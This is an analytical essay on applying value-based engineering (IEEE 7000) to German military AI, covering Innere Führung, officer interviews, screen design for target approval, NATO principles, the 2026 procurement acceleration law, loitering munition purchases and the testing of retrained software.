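Years before a strike, engineers decide whether the officer's screen will show any uncertainty and which button will be easier to reach. The log of the strike records what the officer did with that screen. The German defence ministry (BMVg) requires AI to agree with Innere Führung, but this is too abstract for engineers to build directly. They can build a screen that shows a second picture, and then test whether officers make fewer mistakes with it. Value-based engineering is a method for turning a value into a feature that can be built and tested.

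### The steps of IEEE 7000

The method's main standard is IEEE 7000-2021, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a worldwide professional body. IEEE (2021) describes it as a set of processes for identifying and ranking values with "selected stakeholders" and tracing them through to the design. The standard has civilian origins. Hofstetter and Verbovszky (2023) report in *How AI Learns the Bundeswehr's "Innere Führung"* that one aim was to restrain digital businesses that neglect law and ethics, and that the vote on whether the standard should apply to defence systems was very close.

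The work starts with one system and its intended use. Hofstetter and Verbovszky use the example of a "Smart Gepard", a retired three-person anti-aircraft tank that software would turn into an uncrewed robot. The team has to decide where the tank will operate and whether the system is only the software or also includes the sensors and the outside firms that supply data. A demonstrator concerns auditors, parliament and researchers, whereas a Gepard fighting in Ukraine concerns soldiers, civilians and the opposing government. A certificate under the standard therefore covers a single system and never a whole company.

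The team then asks the people affected about their values. A "value lead", trained in both ethics and engineering, guides the discussion and is supposed to keep personal opinions out of it. The participants examine the system using three ethical theories. They use utilitarianism to consider its good and bad consequences, and duty ethics to ask whether they could want everyone to follow the rule behind its use. They use virtue ethics to consider how long-term use affects people's characters, for example whether someone who sends a Gepard to kill from a distance becomes careless or starts to take killing lightly.

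The value lead sorts the answers under core values (those desirable for their own sake, such as human dignity). Each core value has "value qualities", such as human authorisation of fire, which are the forms it takes in this system. The participants approve the resulting tables and set priorities.

A value quality is too vague to build, so the team turns it into "ethical value requirements", which can be technical, organisational or social but must be testable. Next, the team asks what could threaten each requirement and derives system requirements as safeguards. For example, a display that has to show the right number might do so only on data the developers already knew, so the safeguard is a test on new data. The team ranks ordinary risks by likelihood, but assesses each threat to an intrinsic value, such as dignity, separately. Throughout, the tables link each participant's remark to the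 functions that came from it, so an auditor can trace a button back to who wanted it and why.

The international edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), states that it gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms to apply values such as fairness. This is reasonable for a standard that covers all industries, but two teams could follow every step and build quite different tanks. A buyer therefore learns more from a certificate about how a team worked than about what it built.

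### Ten officers and an uncrewed tank

Yvonne Hofstetter (2022), in *Wie KI Innere Führung lernt*, first applied the standard to the Bundeswehr's doctrine, and Joseph Verbovszky joined her for the English version a year later. The material came from interviews with an unrepresentative sample of ten officers. In a rather leading guiding question, the officers were asked to help explain the tension between Innere Führung and AI so that a "morally good Smart Comrade" would emerge that the Bundeswehr would be glad to use and that would establish technological leadership.

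The officers' ideas of Innere Führung did not converge. Hofstetter notes that interviews of this type often settle on the same terms after ten to twelve people, and she attributes the divergence here to the lack of an objective morality. A simpler explanation is that the doctrine covers a great deal, from conscience to leadership style, and that ten people described different parts of it. One general offered his own definition: "Ethical is when we win and they lose." In German, Hofstetter's list of the officers' values runs from *Abenteuerlust* (adventurousness) to *Zurückhaltung* (restraint). The English version runs from adventurousness to Zeitgeist, presumably to keep the A and the Z, and omits restraint, a value one might want in an armed robot.

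The officers did agree that the military leader who uses AI is responsible for it, and all of them supported its use. They attached conditions, including realistic training and standards for how often the software must reach the right result in a given scenario. They also wanted to decide for themselves whether to use it. One officer granted that an AI's decision might lead to fewer deaths on his own side, but worried that the families of the dead would have nobody to talk to about it.

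Hofstetter and Verbovszky take human dignity as the core value. They list qualities from the interviews under it, including mercy, the duty to help, the ability to discriminate, the ability to decide and the protection of one's own crew. They then derive three technical requirements from human authorisation of fire. The software could show the probability that the target is a legitimate adversary (for instance, 98.9 percent), display a countdown of the seconds in which firing would still be useful, and provide a button for a person to hand the engagement over to the software.

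The first of these needs a more exact definition. In the launcher example at the start, the software was 98.9 percent accurate, yet more than half of its launcher symbols were wrong. The officer needs a calibrated figure, meaning that of 1,000 targets marked "98.9 percent", about 989 turn out to be legitimate.

The countdown is a stranger way to protect dignity, because it hurries the officer as well as informing him. Hofstetter and Verbovszky argue that testable requirements make the ethics of an AI measurable. An engineer can measure whether the countdown is correct, but that doesn't show that the officer weighed anything. The team would also have to specify what the tank does if the countdown reaches zero before he decides. Holding fire would treat his hesitation as a refusal, and firing would replace his authorisation with a timer.

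Both studies belong to GhostPlay, a project on AI-supported decisions in fast defence operations. The Bundeswehr's centre for digital and technology research funds the project. Hofstetter is GhostPlay's value lead and co-manages 21strategies, the company whose interview records the studies cite. The observatory that published the studies is also part of the project. Hofstetter therefore knows the method first-hand but is not a neutral judge of it. The Smart Gepard is a thought experiment, and Hofstetter and Verbovszky report no trial in which officers used the display. Their work makes it plausible that a team can derive a list of requirements from Innere Führung, but it would take an experiment to show whether soldiers judge better with a system that meets those requirements.

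### From "the officer must be able to disagree" to a test

Such an experiment could start from the soldier's responsibility, which depends on his being able to reject a recommendation. The following chain and its figures are invented.

| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Core value | Responsibility |
| Value quality | The officer can disagree with a recommendation |
| Ethical requirement | Before approving, he sees the best evidence against the software's label, and rejecting is as easy as approving |
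| System requirements | The screen shows the next most likely label and a picture that supports it; both buttons take one click; no answer counts as a refusal |
| Threat | The software is confidently wrong and has no second label to show |
| Safeguard | The screen then shows the age and source of the evidence, and what nobody has checked |
| Test | In an exercise, officers reject at least 70 percent of planted false flags and at most 10 percent of real targets |

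For the warehouse in the earlier example, the main label would be "rocket depot". Beside it, the officer would see "furniture store, 31 percent" and a picture of a man tying a sofa to a car roof.

An engineer can check most of the system requirements in an afternoon by confirming that the second label appears and counting the clicks. A supplier might stop there and declare the value fulfilled. But an officer may ignore the second label, or get so used to it that he no longer notices it, so the last row of the table has to be tested with people.

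Suppose two groups of officers review the same flags, and the examiners have planted 100 false ones. The group using the ordinary screen rejects 60 of them, and the group shown contrary evidence rejects 80. The observed gain is 20 percentage points, and by a standard calculation the true gain is probably between 8 and 32 points. With only 20 planted flags, the groups would reject 12 and 16 at the same rates, and the difference might be due to chance. The calculation assumes that errors are independent. One careless officer who reviewed a third of the flags could distort the comparison, so the exercise needs many officers as well as many flags.

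The pass mark of 70 percent is a value judgement that does not follow from any step in the chain. In the invented town with 29 false flags, a staff that just reached the mark would approve about 9 strikes on unlawful targets. Someone has to decide whether this is acceptable and sign the decision. The BMVg requires its projects to set accepted error tolerances, but its concept contains no figures.

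Planted false flags also test only whether an officer will object when the system mislabels a target. An officer must be able to object when the label is right but the strike would still be wrong, as with a real launcher beside a full hospital. Examiners could include such cases, but they would first have to agree on which strikes an officer should question, and experienced lawyers and commanders will not always agree. It would be better to discuss these cases with the officers after the exercise than to score them.

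### NATO's list and the FCAS forum

NATO starts with a fixed list of principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the mitigation of bias. Hofstetter and Verbovszky dislike such lists because they narrow what an engineer looks for. They think any software should have qualities such as robustness and transparency as a matter of course, and that these are far from enough to realise a value like dignity. An advantage of a list is that every ally can ask a supplier the same questions.

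Even a short list of principles can lose a requirement when a national document summarises it. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by a German sensor maker and a research institute, distinguishes governance from governability, a property of the system that lets a user override it at any point or switch it off. The BMVg's summary of NATO's principles mentions "governance" and the other principles, but not governability. The ministry demands human control elsewhere, so this is probably only a loose translation. Still, an engineer who worked from that summary alone would not know that the system needs an off switch.

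NATO's Responsible AI Assessment and Toolkit is meant to help projects across the alliance comply with the principles in a uniform way. The BMVg intends to use it if NATO's current tests of the toolkit succeed. The ministry will make purely national additions to allied norms only where they are legally or politically unavoidable. This saves effort and keeps allied systems compatible, but Innere Führung is a purely national doctrine. A German project that wanted to require contrary evidence on the screen would have to fit the requirement under one of NATO's headings, perhaps explainability, or argue that it is unavoidable. The project could make a good case for that by citing the ministry's own rule that AI must agree with Innere Führung.

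The two approaches could also be combined. Hofstetter and Verbovszky report that NATO was considering whether to reuse or amend IEEE 7000. The allied list could then serve as a minimum, and each project could use the standard to find what the list lacks for its own system.

As part of the ethics work for FCAS, the European combat aircraft programme, Airbus and the Fraunhofer institute FKIE set up an expert forum in 2019 on the responsible use of new technologies. Engineers also tried out the European Union's checklist for trustworthy AI on possible uses such as target recognition. Hofstetter and Verbovszky find this checklist too narrow, but the timing was sensible because changing a requirement costs little before the aircraft is built.

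### The harpoon on the periscope screen

HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB come closest to describing what an operator would see on a screen. They reduce earlier lists to five principles (traceability, proportionality, governability, responsibility and reliability) and apply them to three imagined systems. In the first, a submarine's periscope picks up three vessels. The software labels two as civilian but cannot classify the third, so it draws a red box around it and displays a warning. The officer sees the confidence for both labels and how a mistake in either direction could harm the submarine or civilians.

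He has to click to confirm that he has noticed the warning, and the system logs the click. Two heatmaps then mark the parts of the picture that counted towards each label. The bow counted towards "military". He zooms in, sees a whaling harpoon, concludes that the vessel is a fishing boat and orders the submarine to dive to avoid a collision.

To show that this is realistic, HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB ran existing methods on a picture of a whaling ship. The highest score was 28 percent for "training ship", which they count as rather civilian, followed by 20 percent for "patrol boat". The officer can use this contrary evidence because he can recognise a harpoon.

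But the warning appears because the software's scores were low and close together. If the software had given "patrol boat" 90 percent, the officer would presumably have seen an ordinary label and no warning. The picture of the whaler was also chosen for the purpose, the screens are sketches, and HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB report no trial with officers. A planted-error test would have to include cases where the software is confident but wrong, because this design handles those worst.

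The third system goes much further, supplying the legal assessment as well as the facts. It is an assistant that answers questions in a chat window. An operator watching a town asks whether an enemy vehicle is now an eligible target, and the assistant replies that it is not, because there is a school nearby. Later it reports that a convoy elsewhere has become a valid target, and the operator verifies this and approves. The protection of the school is welcome, but the person who modelled the rules of engagement before the mission has done much of the weighing that the officer should do. This design would meet a requirement that a human approve every target, but it would do badly on the requirement that he be able to disagree, unless the assistant also gave him the reasons against its answer.

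### Who ranks the values, and who is missing?

Engineers cannot maximise every value at once. Reading contrary evidence takes perhaps ten seconds, and the frigate under attack by nine missiles had about eleven seconds for each. Requiring a system to show such evidence makes sense for a warehouse but could get the frigate sunk. IEEE 7000 handles this conflict fairly well because engineers apply it to each system in its own setting, so the frigate's team can drop the requirement and record why.

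A conflict is harder to resolve when it falls within a single core value. Hofstetter and Verbovszky put both mercy and the protection of one's own crew under human dignity. If an enemy soldier walks towards a crewed tank and may be about to surrender, mercy is a reason to wait, and the crew's safety may be a reason to fire. Removing the crew eases this conflict, because an uncrewed tank can wait without putting a crew at risk. But it also distances the operator, and killing may come to feel trivial. No table of values can settle which effect is larger, but a team that labels both "dignity" may not notice that it has a choice to make.

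Hofstetter and Verbovszky's method of setting priorities suits an army badly because it takes into account the manufacturer's mission, vision and justified economic interests. This may be normal for a commercial product, but a weapon supplier's profit should not be weighed against civilian lives. The armed forces should therefore set the priorities themselves and treat cost as a separate limit.

The people a strike may kill have no say in it. Civilians are among those affected in the Ukrainian version of the Gepard example, but the interviews were only with officers. An army cannot invite the inhabitants of a future battlefield to a workshop, but it could invite people who know what strikes do, such as doctors from war zones, Red Cross staff or relatives of the dead at Kunduz. They might ask for things an officer would not think of. For example, a family from Kunduz might want the software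 to remind a commander, before he attacks a crowd, that he can still order a low pass to scatter it. Such proxies cannot consent on anyone's behalf, but the record would at least show what they asked for and who turned it down.

### Paperwork and character

A supplier can produce every document that a standard requires without changing the design. *Whitepaper zur ethischen Verantwortung beim Einsatz von KI in der militärischen Aufklärung* (2025), by HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB, suggests how easily this could happen. It assesses three imaginary systems against five principles, and none of the fifteen assessments concludes that the design falls short. It even states that asking the user to decide whether a vessel is civilian or military guarantees proportionality, although a tired officer can give the wrong answer. When Fraunhofer IOSB announced the paper, it stated that military AI can be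 used responsibly if designers consistently respect ethical principles, but because the systems were imaginary, no failure in use could have counted against this claim.

An assessment is more useful if a design can fail it. This requires the buyer to set the pass mark before the test, someone other than the supplier to plant the test errors, and the record to include the versions that failed. If the buyer has never seen a version fail, the test may have been too easy.

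The most fundamental objection is that Innere Führung describes a person's character, not a property that software could have. Hofstetter and Verbovszky quote an officer who told the interviewers that they were in effect creating "Innere Führung for AI", but their own argument supports the objection. They hold that software does not act freely, and that law leaves people free because they are able to break it. They consider a car that will not start until everyone has fastened their seat belts an example of coercion and moral paternalism.

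By that reasoning, software that blocks every strike on a clinic does not make a soldier more conscientious, because it takes the decision away from him. The block is still right because it protects the patients, and where the law leaves no room for discretion, that matters more than giving an officer the chance to show character. For decisions that do call for judgement, engineers can provide evidence, time and an easy way to say no, but courage and mercy have to come from the officer.

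The armed forces have never had a reliable test of character for people either. One officer in the interviews said that a superior can only live by his values and hope that this shapes his soldiers, without knowing whether it does. With software, the armed forces can at least run a narrow check on one concern from virtue ethics, that long use makes people careless. The Bundeswehr could repeat the planted-error test with the same officers after a year. If they rejected 80 of the 100 false flags the first time and only 50 the second, the drop would reflect a change in the officers, since the screen would be the same.

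## Fast procurement and the checks that take time

An exercise with planted false flags takes weeks to prepare and keeps officers from other work, so a buyer in a hurry may be tempted to skip it. In Germany, parliament has passed a law to speed up military purchases, and the government plans to raise defence spending from about 108 billion euros in 2026 to 139.6 billion in 2027, according to the Bundestag's *Deutlicher Anstieg bei den Verteidigungsausgaben* (2026). Whether faster purchasing harms judgement and accountability depends on which steps the army shortens or skips.

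### From a capability gap to a delivered system

Suppose a brigade reports that it cannot find enemy rocket launchers quickly enough. The ministry records a capability gap, and an integrated project team analyses it. The team writes a functional requirement with a proposed solution, such as software that searches drone video. Officials then negotiate a contract. If it is worth more than 25 million euros, the Finance Ministry submits it to the Bundestag's budget committee, which must approve it before anyone signs. The supplier builds or adapts the system, and the Bundeswehr tests and authorises it before the brigade receives it.

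In K-9000/102, the BMVg attaches checks to most of these steps:

| Step | Question | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis by the project team | Does the EU's AI Act apply, given the system's purpose? | Law |
| Specification and contract | Do they contain the minimum standards for AI? | Law and ethics |
| Budget committee's vote | Should the state spend this money? | Parliament's control of spending |
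| Tests | Does the system pass its quality tests and, if the risk is high, its zero-failure tests? | Reliability |
| Conformity check | Does it comply with the law, NATO's principles, ethical norms and democratic values? | Law and ethics |
| Separate weapons review | If it is a weapon, would international law forbid its use? | Law |
| Authorisation for use | Has it passed the tests and the conformity check? | All users |

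The vote comes from parliamentary practice and the rest from the concept. The first legal question is which rules the project can leave aside, which is an odd place to start. The ministry wants the team to settle this as early as possible, and describes the AI Act's documentation duties as bureaucratic hurdles that can delay the growth of capabilities. A project that falls outside the AI Act still has to follow the concept's own documentation rules. But a lawyer who joins the team only to classify the system may never learn how many targets an officer will have to approve in an hour.

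The explicit ethical check comes late, at the conformity stage, after the ministry has signed the contract and the supplier has designed the screen. If the specification required that rejecting a target be as easy as approving it, the examiners can hold the supplier to that. Otherwise, the Bundeswehr has to pay for a change or accept the screen as it is.

Users' experience is the least protected. The ministry wants their feedback but does not require future users to try the system by any set stage of the purchase.

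### What the acceleration law changed

The government justified its bill by citing the threat from Russia, which the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur beschleunigten Planung und Beschaffung für die Bundeswehr* (2025) describes as the greatest and most immediate danger to the allies' security. Parliament adopted the law on 15 January 2026, as the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur beschleunigten Planung und Beschaffung für die Bundeswehr* (2026) records. The law firm Freshfields notes that the rules took effect on 14 February and will last until the end of 2035.

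The *Gesetz zur beschleunigten Planung und Beschaffung für die Bundeswehr* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) mostly loosens the rules on competition and money. Buyers no longer have to split large contracts into lots. They may open a tender before securing the funding, agree to advance payments more easily, and restrict bidding to firms in the EU. Where compelling urgency rules out the normal deadlines, they may negotiate without first inviting firms to compete, but only for what they need until a competitive award. If an award broke the rules, the review body can let the contract stand for compelling reasons of public interest, but it must then fine the buyer up to 10 percent of the contract's value or shorten the contract.

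On paper, the new procurement act did not change weapons review, technical testing, authorisation for use or the budget committee's vote. None of its twenty section headings concerns them. A treaty also requires Germany to carry out the weapons review, so a procurement act could not release it from that duty.

Fast procurement may still weaken these checks indirectly. Buyers should now look first for products already on the market, including the civilian market. This saves years of development, but the product's screen is already designed, so any requirement derived from Innere Führung becomes a request for changes. A supplier who has already received part of the money and faces no competitor also has less reason to grant such a request.

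When buyers apply the rules on non-EU bidders to weapons purchases, they must consider the effects on Europe's technological sovereignty and production. They do not have to document this, so an investigator could not establish whether they had done it.

Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, explains that another part of the act should allow buyers to hold pre-commercial competitions to find innovative ideas, followed by a regular award procedure. The Bundeswehr could use such a competition to let officers try several target-finding programs on the same images, with planted errors, before it signs a contract.

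The government had already raised the value limits for smaller Bundeswehr contracts from 1 August 2025, according to the Bundestag's committee report on the bill, and it is working on further changes. The Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines Bundeswehr-Infrastrukturbeschleunigungsgesetzes* (2026), a follow-up bill of August 2026, deals with construction. More important for AI, the procurement act requires the government to report by 31 December 2026 on whether other laws need exemptions for the Bundeswehr, and to propose them by 30 June 2027. Those proposals could weaken checks that the act left in place.

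### Does the 25-million-euro vote slow things down?

A contract's price determines whether the Bundestag's budget committee votes on it. The committee's agenda *Tagesordnung 21. und 22. Sitzung* includes an order for 115 mobile field kitchens. A target-ranking program for 20 million euros could do far more harm than field kitchens, but it would not need a vote.

Table.Media's *25 million euro threshold* (2025) reports that the head of the Bundeswehr's procurement office reopened the debate about the threshold in August 2025. A year later, Thomas Röwekamp, the Christian Democrat who chairs the defence committee, proposed replacing the votes with a parliamentary body that would oversee planning, according to Großwald's *Germany's Defence Procurement* (2026), a running record of German arms purchases compiled from official and press reports.

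The same record suggests that the vote is seldom the main obstacle. In 2025 the committee dealt with 103 contracts worth more than 83.5 billion euros. On 8 July 2026 it approved 16 projects worth over 9.5 billion euros in one sitting, as *Haushaltsausschuss billigt Rüstungsprojekte für 9,5 Milliarden* also reports. One was a frigate order that had been taken off the agenda a few days earlier because of doubts within the governing coalition.

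The votes can delay projects, though. The July sitting was the last before the summer recess, and the next contracts came up on 23 September. A project that narrowly missed the July date waited 77 days, on top of the time officials spent preparing the papers. A special sitting in August would remove most of that wait and keep the votes in place.

In April the committee paused an order for tank containers worth about 263 million euros because the unit price had risen by 105 percent. At the old price, the same containers would have cost about 128 million. Taking some weeks to ask about the 135 million euro increase seems reasonable.

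### The loitering munitions from contract to brigade

The Bundeswehr's purchase of loitering munitions shows how these steps fit together in practice.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 February 2026 | Budget committee approves a first purchase from Helsing and Stark, with conditions |
| February 2026 | Contracts with Helsing and Stark |
| April 2026 | Contract with Rheinmetall |
| 2 November 2026 | Defence minister Boris Pistorius says technical qualification is "a few weeks" away |
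| November 2026 | First trial in a tactical exercise, in Lithuania |
| From 2027 | Panzerbrigade 45 in Lithuania receives the munitions as the first unit |

The Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Haushaltsausschuss bewilligt Kamikazedrohnen mit Auflagen* (2026) reports the date of the vote, Großwald reports the November statement, and the Berliner Zeitung reports the contracts, the trial and the delivery plan. If the first contracts followed the vote, as the procedure requires, they came no more than three days after it.

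ZDFheute's *Haushaltsausschuss billigt Kamikaze-Drohnen für Bundeswehr* reports that the first order of kamikaze drones for the Bundeswehr was worth about 540 million euros, roughly 12 percent of the 4.4 billion the ministry planned to spend on such munitions over the coming years. The budget committee capped purchases from each company at one billion euros, imposed reporting duties, and wants to approve each further order separately, even below the cap. Normally its approval covers the full value of a contract.

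Ulrich Thoden, the Left's defence spokesman, doubted at the time that the companies had completed the necessary tests and that the munitions were ready for series production. His party opposes the purchase altogether, so he was not neutral, but later developments partly support his doubts. More than eight months after the vote, the technical qualification was still incomplete and the warhead was still being tested. Parliament had approved several thousand munitions from each company before the Bundeswehr knew that they met its requirements.

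This order of events is not necessarily reckless. Volksstimme's *Haushaltsausschuss billigt Kamikazedrohnen für Bundeswehr* reports that the Bundeswehr had already tested the munitions and given the companies its own requirements. The German versions therefore differ from those Ukraine uses, so they no longer count as combat-proven and have to pass extensive German tests and a trial with the troops. A company can hardly develop a special version without a contract, and the committee limited the risk by approving only a small part of the planned total.

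The tests and the trial in Lithuania seem to have run close together, which saves time if the Bundeswehr can still act on what the soldiers find. The army wants its first battery ready by 2027 and five more by 2029. If soldiers discover a fault in November 2026, the commander of a battery due the next year will feel some pressure to call it minor.

The concept K-9000/102 came into force on 9 April 2026, after the contracts with Helsing and Stark, so its rule that contracts must contain minimum standards for AI came too late for them. The ministry may have agreed on similar terms anyway. Any munition that the Bundeswehr had not authorised by 9 April must still go through the conformity check and the authorisation for use, so these late steps matter more than they should. The government says it comprehensively examines whether international law would forbid a new weapon's use. Much depends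 on that examination, because it is disputed whether there is sufficient control of the munitions.

### The argument for cutting checks

Supporters of faster procurement rarely set out their reasoning in full. In its boldest form it would run like this:

1. Adversaries field military AI sooner than Germany does.
2. Delay costs soldiers' lives.
3. Checks cause much of the delay.
4. So Germany should cut the checks.

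The claim that **adversaries field AI sooner** is broadly credible. Russia is adapping its weapons to the war it is fighting, and the German defence ministry (BMVg) expects opponents to test and use AI outside German moral and legal standards. The clearest gap, however, may be with Ukraine, a friendly country. Marc Wietfeld, a former soldier who founded the robot maker ARX Robotics, says that Germany and NATO lack anything comparable to Delta, the Ukrainian software that merges sensor data into a live picture (Sonnewald, in *KI und Krieg*). Wietfeld has a commercial interest, since he plans to build something similar with Helsing, but Ukraine does seem to be ahead. Its developers get reports from soldiers who use the software in battle, which probably explains more of its speed than an absence of rules does.

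Being first also has limited value if the technology changes quickly. When the munitions were approved, Pistorius said nobody knew whether drones would still dominate the war in five years. That uncertainty counts against both long checks, because the weapon might be obsolete by the time they are finished, and large early orders, because they might leave the military with a large stock of obsolete weapons.

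In a war, delaying equipment that works leads to deaths. In peacetime, delay does so only if war comes before the equipment does, or if the missing equipment makes an attack more likely. The same system can also cause deaths if it has a fault that a check would have caught. An invented example shows how staff might weigh the risk of not using a system against the risk of using it, as the BMVg requires.

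Suppose a check would delay a system by three months. The chance of war in those months is 1 percent, and the system would save 200 lives if war came, so waiting loses an expected 0.01 × 200 = 2 lives. If the army skips the check, there is a 10 percent chance that the system it fields has a serious fault. The chance of war before anyone finds the fault is 20 percent, and in a war the fault would kill 300 people. Skipping the check therefore loses an expected 0.1 × 0.2 × 300 = 6 lives, so the army should wait.

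If the war has already started, waiting means 200 deaths and skipping the check means 0.1 × 300 = 30. The army should then issue the system and look for faults while using it. A brigade under attack can have good reasons to accept software that a peacetime buyer should refuse. Examples from Ukraine therefore do not transfer directly to a purchase by the procurement office in Koblenz. The calculation does not distinguish between the lives of soldiers and civilians, and no result could make an unlawful weapon lawful.

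**Checks cause the delay.** The evidence for this premise is weaker. Großwald lists several large delays in 2026, and most of them arose elsewhere:

- Internal Bundeswehr papers put series deliveries of the Skyranger, an air-defence vehicle, about a year behind schedule.
- Rheinmetall says that negotiations have pushed an order for about 1,800 Boxer armoured vehicles into 2027.
- The government cancelled the F126 frigate after its expected cost had risen from about 10 billion euros towards 18 billion.

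In the budget debate of September 2026, a member of the opposition AfD complained that the government had wasted 2.3 billion euros on the frigate. Earlier scrutiny might have saved money. One item on Großwald's list does involve a check, since Rheinmetall blamed part of its lower sales forecast on the late acceptance of artillery ammunition. Slow inspectors or faulty shells could have caused that delay.

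These are mostly ships and vehicles, and software may be different. An eight-week check is about 4 percent of the time between the frigate order of July 2026 and the first delivery, due in December 2029. If engineers can adapt a recognition model in four weeks, the same check takes two thirds of the total time, so checks could become the slowest part of an AI purchase.

Zowislo-Grünewald and colleagues blame the organisation more broadly. They describe a "valley of death" between concept and implementation, with processing cycles of several years, and criticise over-cautious leaders, a low tolerance for mistakes and a rigid reading of the precautionary principle. They want simpler contract awards, direct contracts for short innovation partnerships, and fewer rounds of internal sign-off. They also want the Bundeswehr to use the legal framework fully and stop doing more than it requires. Their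 paper grew out of a one-day workshop with 53 participants from Germany and Estonia. It reports what insiders find frustrating but doesn't measure delays, so it cannot show whether projects were held up by legal review or by coordination between offices.

Even if the first three premises were true, it would not follow that the checks should be cut, because they protect different things. Dropping the division into lots may disadvantage smaller firms, while dropping the test for false alarms may kill people in a furniture warehouse. Zowislo-Grünewald and colleagues argue hard for speed but do not conclude that the checks should be cut. They want an ethics board, teams that attack the software to find its weaknesses, reproducible benchmarks, and ethical requirements in specifications and approval documents.

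The BMVg's rule that the concept should not "substantially" restrict or delay responsible use falls between the two positions. The rule is sensible when read with the duty to weigh risks on both sides, since a delay that prevents serious harm may be justified. But a project leader with a delivery date can read it as a limit on how long a check may take, regardless of what the check might find. The ministry could prevent this by stating that the rule does not apply to the weapons review or to failed zero-failure tests.

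### Who chooses the fast lane?

On 20 May 2026 Pistorius presented a reform of the procurement office, which has about 13,000 staff. According to Großwald, the office will sort projects into three lanes: Fast Track for urgent or off-the-shelf purchases, Innovation for new technology, and Komplex for major programmes. Pistorius said Germany did not have years to spare. The ministry has not published milestones for measuring whether the reform works.

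The office assigns lanes by urgency, availability and complexity, none of which measures how much harm a mistake could do. A program that ranks targets may be urgently wanted and available off the shelf, so it could end up in the same lane as rifle sights. When assigning a lane, the office could also ask whether the system will influence a decision to use force. If it will, the purchase can still be fast, but a lawyer, an experienced targeting officer and an independent tester should be on the team from the first week.

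### The innovation centre at Erding

The Bundeswehr has opened its first innovation centre at a former air base in Erding, Bavaria. Sonnewald reports in *Wie Künstliche Intelligenz das Gefechtsfeld verändert* that young defence firms work there with troops, the Technical University of Munich and large companies such as Rheinmetall and Airbus. Together they develop and test uncrewed systems on land and in the air.

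This gives soldiers a say much earlier than the formal procedure does. A sergeant who can't read a warning in sunlight can tell the programmer the same afternoon. Changes are cheap at that stage because the army hasn't ordered anything yet.

However, soldiers who have spent a year improving a product may want it to succeed, which would make them poor judges of whether it should. Independent validation under the concept's four-eyes principle is therefore especially important for products from Erding. Sonnewald also points out that, without binding international rules, start-ups have to weigh ethical and legal risks themselves. Start-ups can contribute to this assessment, but the state that will use the weapon cannot leave it to them.

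Tytan Technologies, a young Munich firm at Erding, makes interceptor drones that find, follow and destroy enemy drones. A soldier launches the interceptor and at the end approves the target the software proposes. Balász Nagy, who runs Tytan, says the person must be able to check the decision and make it himself. On 21 October 2026 the procurement office ordered six counter-drone systems from the company, according to Großwald. The published notice gives neither a price nor a delivery date. If the order cost less than 25 million euros, the budget committee did not have to vote on it.

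An interceptor that hits a drone over open country poses little danger to civilians, so a light procedure may be right. The same procedure would be less suitable if the firm later adapted the interceptor's software to find vehicles.

Speed can also be a feature of the product being bought. At a technology day in Erding, companies promised to cut the time between detecting and attacking a target from hours to a few minutes. Wietfeld argues that more autonomy protects a country's own soldiers. Sauer warned that if the development continues unchecked, people will at some point become the bottleneck. If a specification demands five minutes from detection to attack, nobody can spend half an hour checking a warehouse. The project team should therefore specify how long the officer needs for each type of target, and let the supplier shorten only the remaining steps.

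### Saving time without dropping checks

Some delay comes from doing the steps one after another. If development takes nine months, the legal review three and the troop trial two, the purchase takes 14 months in sequence. If the lawyers and soldiers start work on the first usable version, it may take ten, including a final month to review later changes. Early legal advice also prevents expensive redesign. A lawyer who hears in the first week that a munition will search for targets without a data link can ask for a time limit on the search before engineers design the software.

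Staged approval has already worked for spending on the munitions. According to Großwald, the budget committee reserves the right to check later call-offs against the original assumptions about price and quantity. The committee could also check results from the tests and the troops. The ministry might have to report, for example, how often the munition picked the wrong object in an exercise and what it did when a jammer cut the link. The companies would then have a financial reason to fix those faults.

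Reusable components save time too. The BMVg expects reusable AI systems to reduce the effort of checking, and wants engineers to design the process for automated testing and risk monitoring once, so that each project can submit it for certification. This works well for parts that do not depend on where the army uses the system, such as the log or the reject button, but badly for accuracy, because software that is reliable over an armoured column can be mostly wrong in a town. A project may reuse the code and its test record but has to repeat the test on pictures from the new setting.

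The ministry could also hire more examiners, but it wants to create any new roles within existing resources. It admits that its resources for managing AI risks are limited and that it cannot manage all of them to the same extent. If one team can examine 10 systems a year and the Bundeswehr buys 15, the queue grows by five every year. After three years, a new system waits 18 months to be examined. Buyers will then complain about the check, although the examination itself takes only a few weeks. A second team of 20 people at 100,000 euros each would cost two million euros a year, in a defence budget of almost 140 billion.

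Trial units are useful only if their verdict can affect later decisions. Panzerbrigade 45 is hosting the first tactical trial and is also the first customer, so its soldiers will know the munitions better than officials in Berlin. Before the next call-off, the ministry could ask them which targets the software misidentified, how often they wanted to abort and could not, and whether they would order the same munition again. The budget committee should receive their answers unedited, in a classified annex if necessary.

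## Testing and legal review of software that keeps changing

Testers approve one version of the software for one use, based on one set of data. The supplier may have replaced that version by the time a brigade reports that its munitions picked out the wrong objects. Opinio Juris' *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (2026) explains that the legal review of weapons also assumes that a check before a system enters service gives assurance for as long as it is in use. That assumption is fair for a rifle but poor for AI, which suppliers increasingly deliver as a service and retrain while the armed forces are using it.

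*Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, describes a case that participants discussed at a symposium. The enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and the sensors no longer recognise the tanks as military objectives. The software has not changed, but its test results no longer describe how well it works. Engineers may then retrain the model within hours so that it finds the tanks again, but nobody knows what else the new version does differently. It might, for instance, flag a trailer full of the old tyres that farmers use to weigh down silage covers. Test results also lose their value when an army moves the same software from open country to a town.

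### The ministry's chain of checks

The BMVg expects frequent change and wants engineers to adapt weapon systems in particular at a "relatively high" frequency. Retraining is required if the data, the operational requirements or the regulations have changed substantially, or if the system shows systematic errors in use. But the software should not keep learning in the field. The ministry wants development and operation to run on separate platforms, with quality checks and a release decision between them. Each update should therefore be a distinct, released version, which at least gives testers a fixed version to test.

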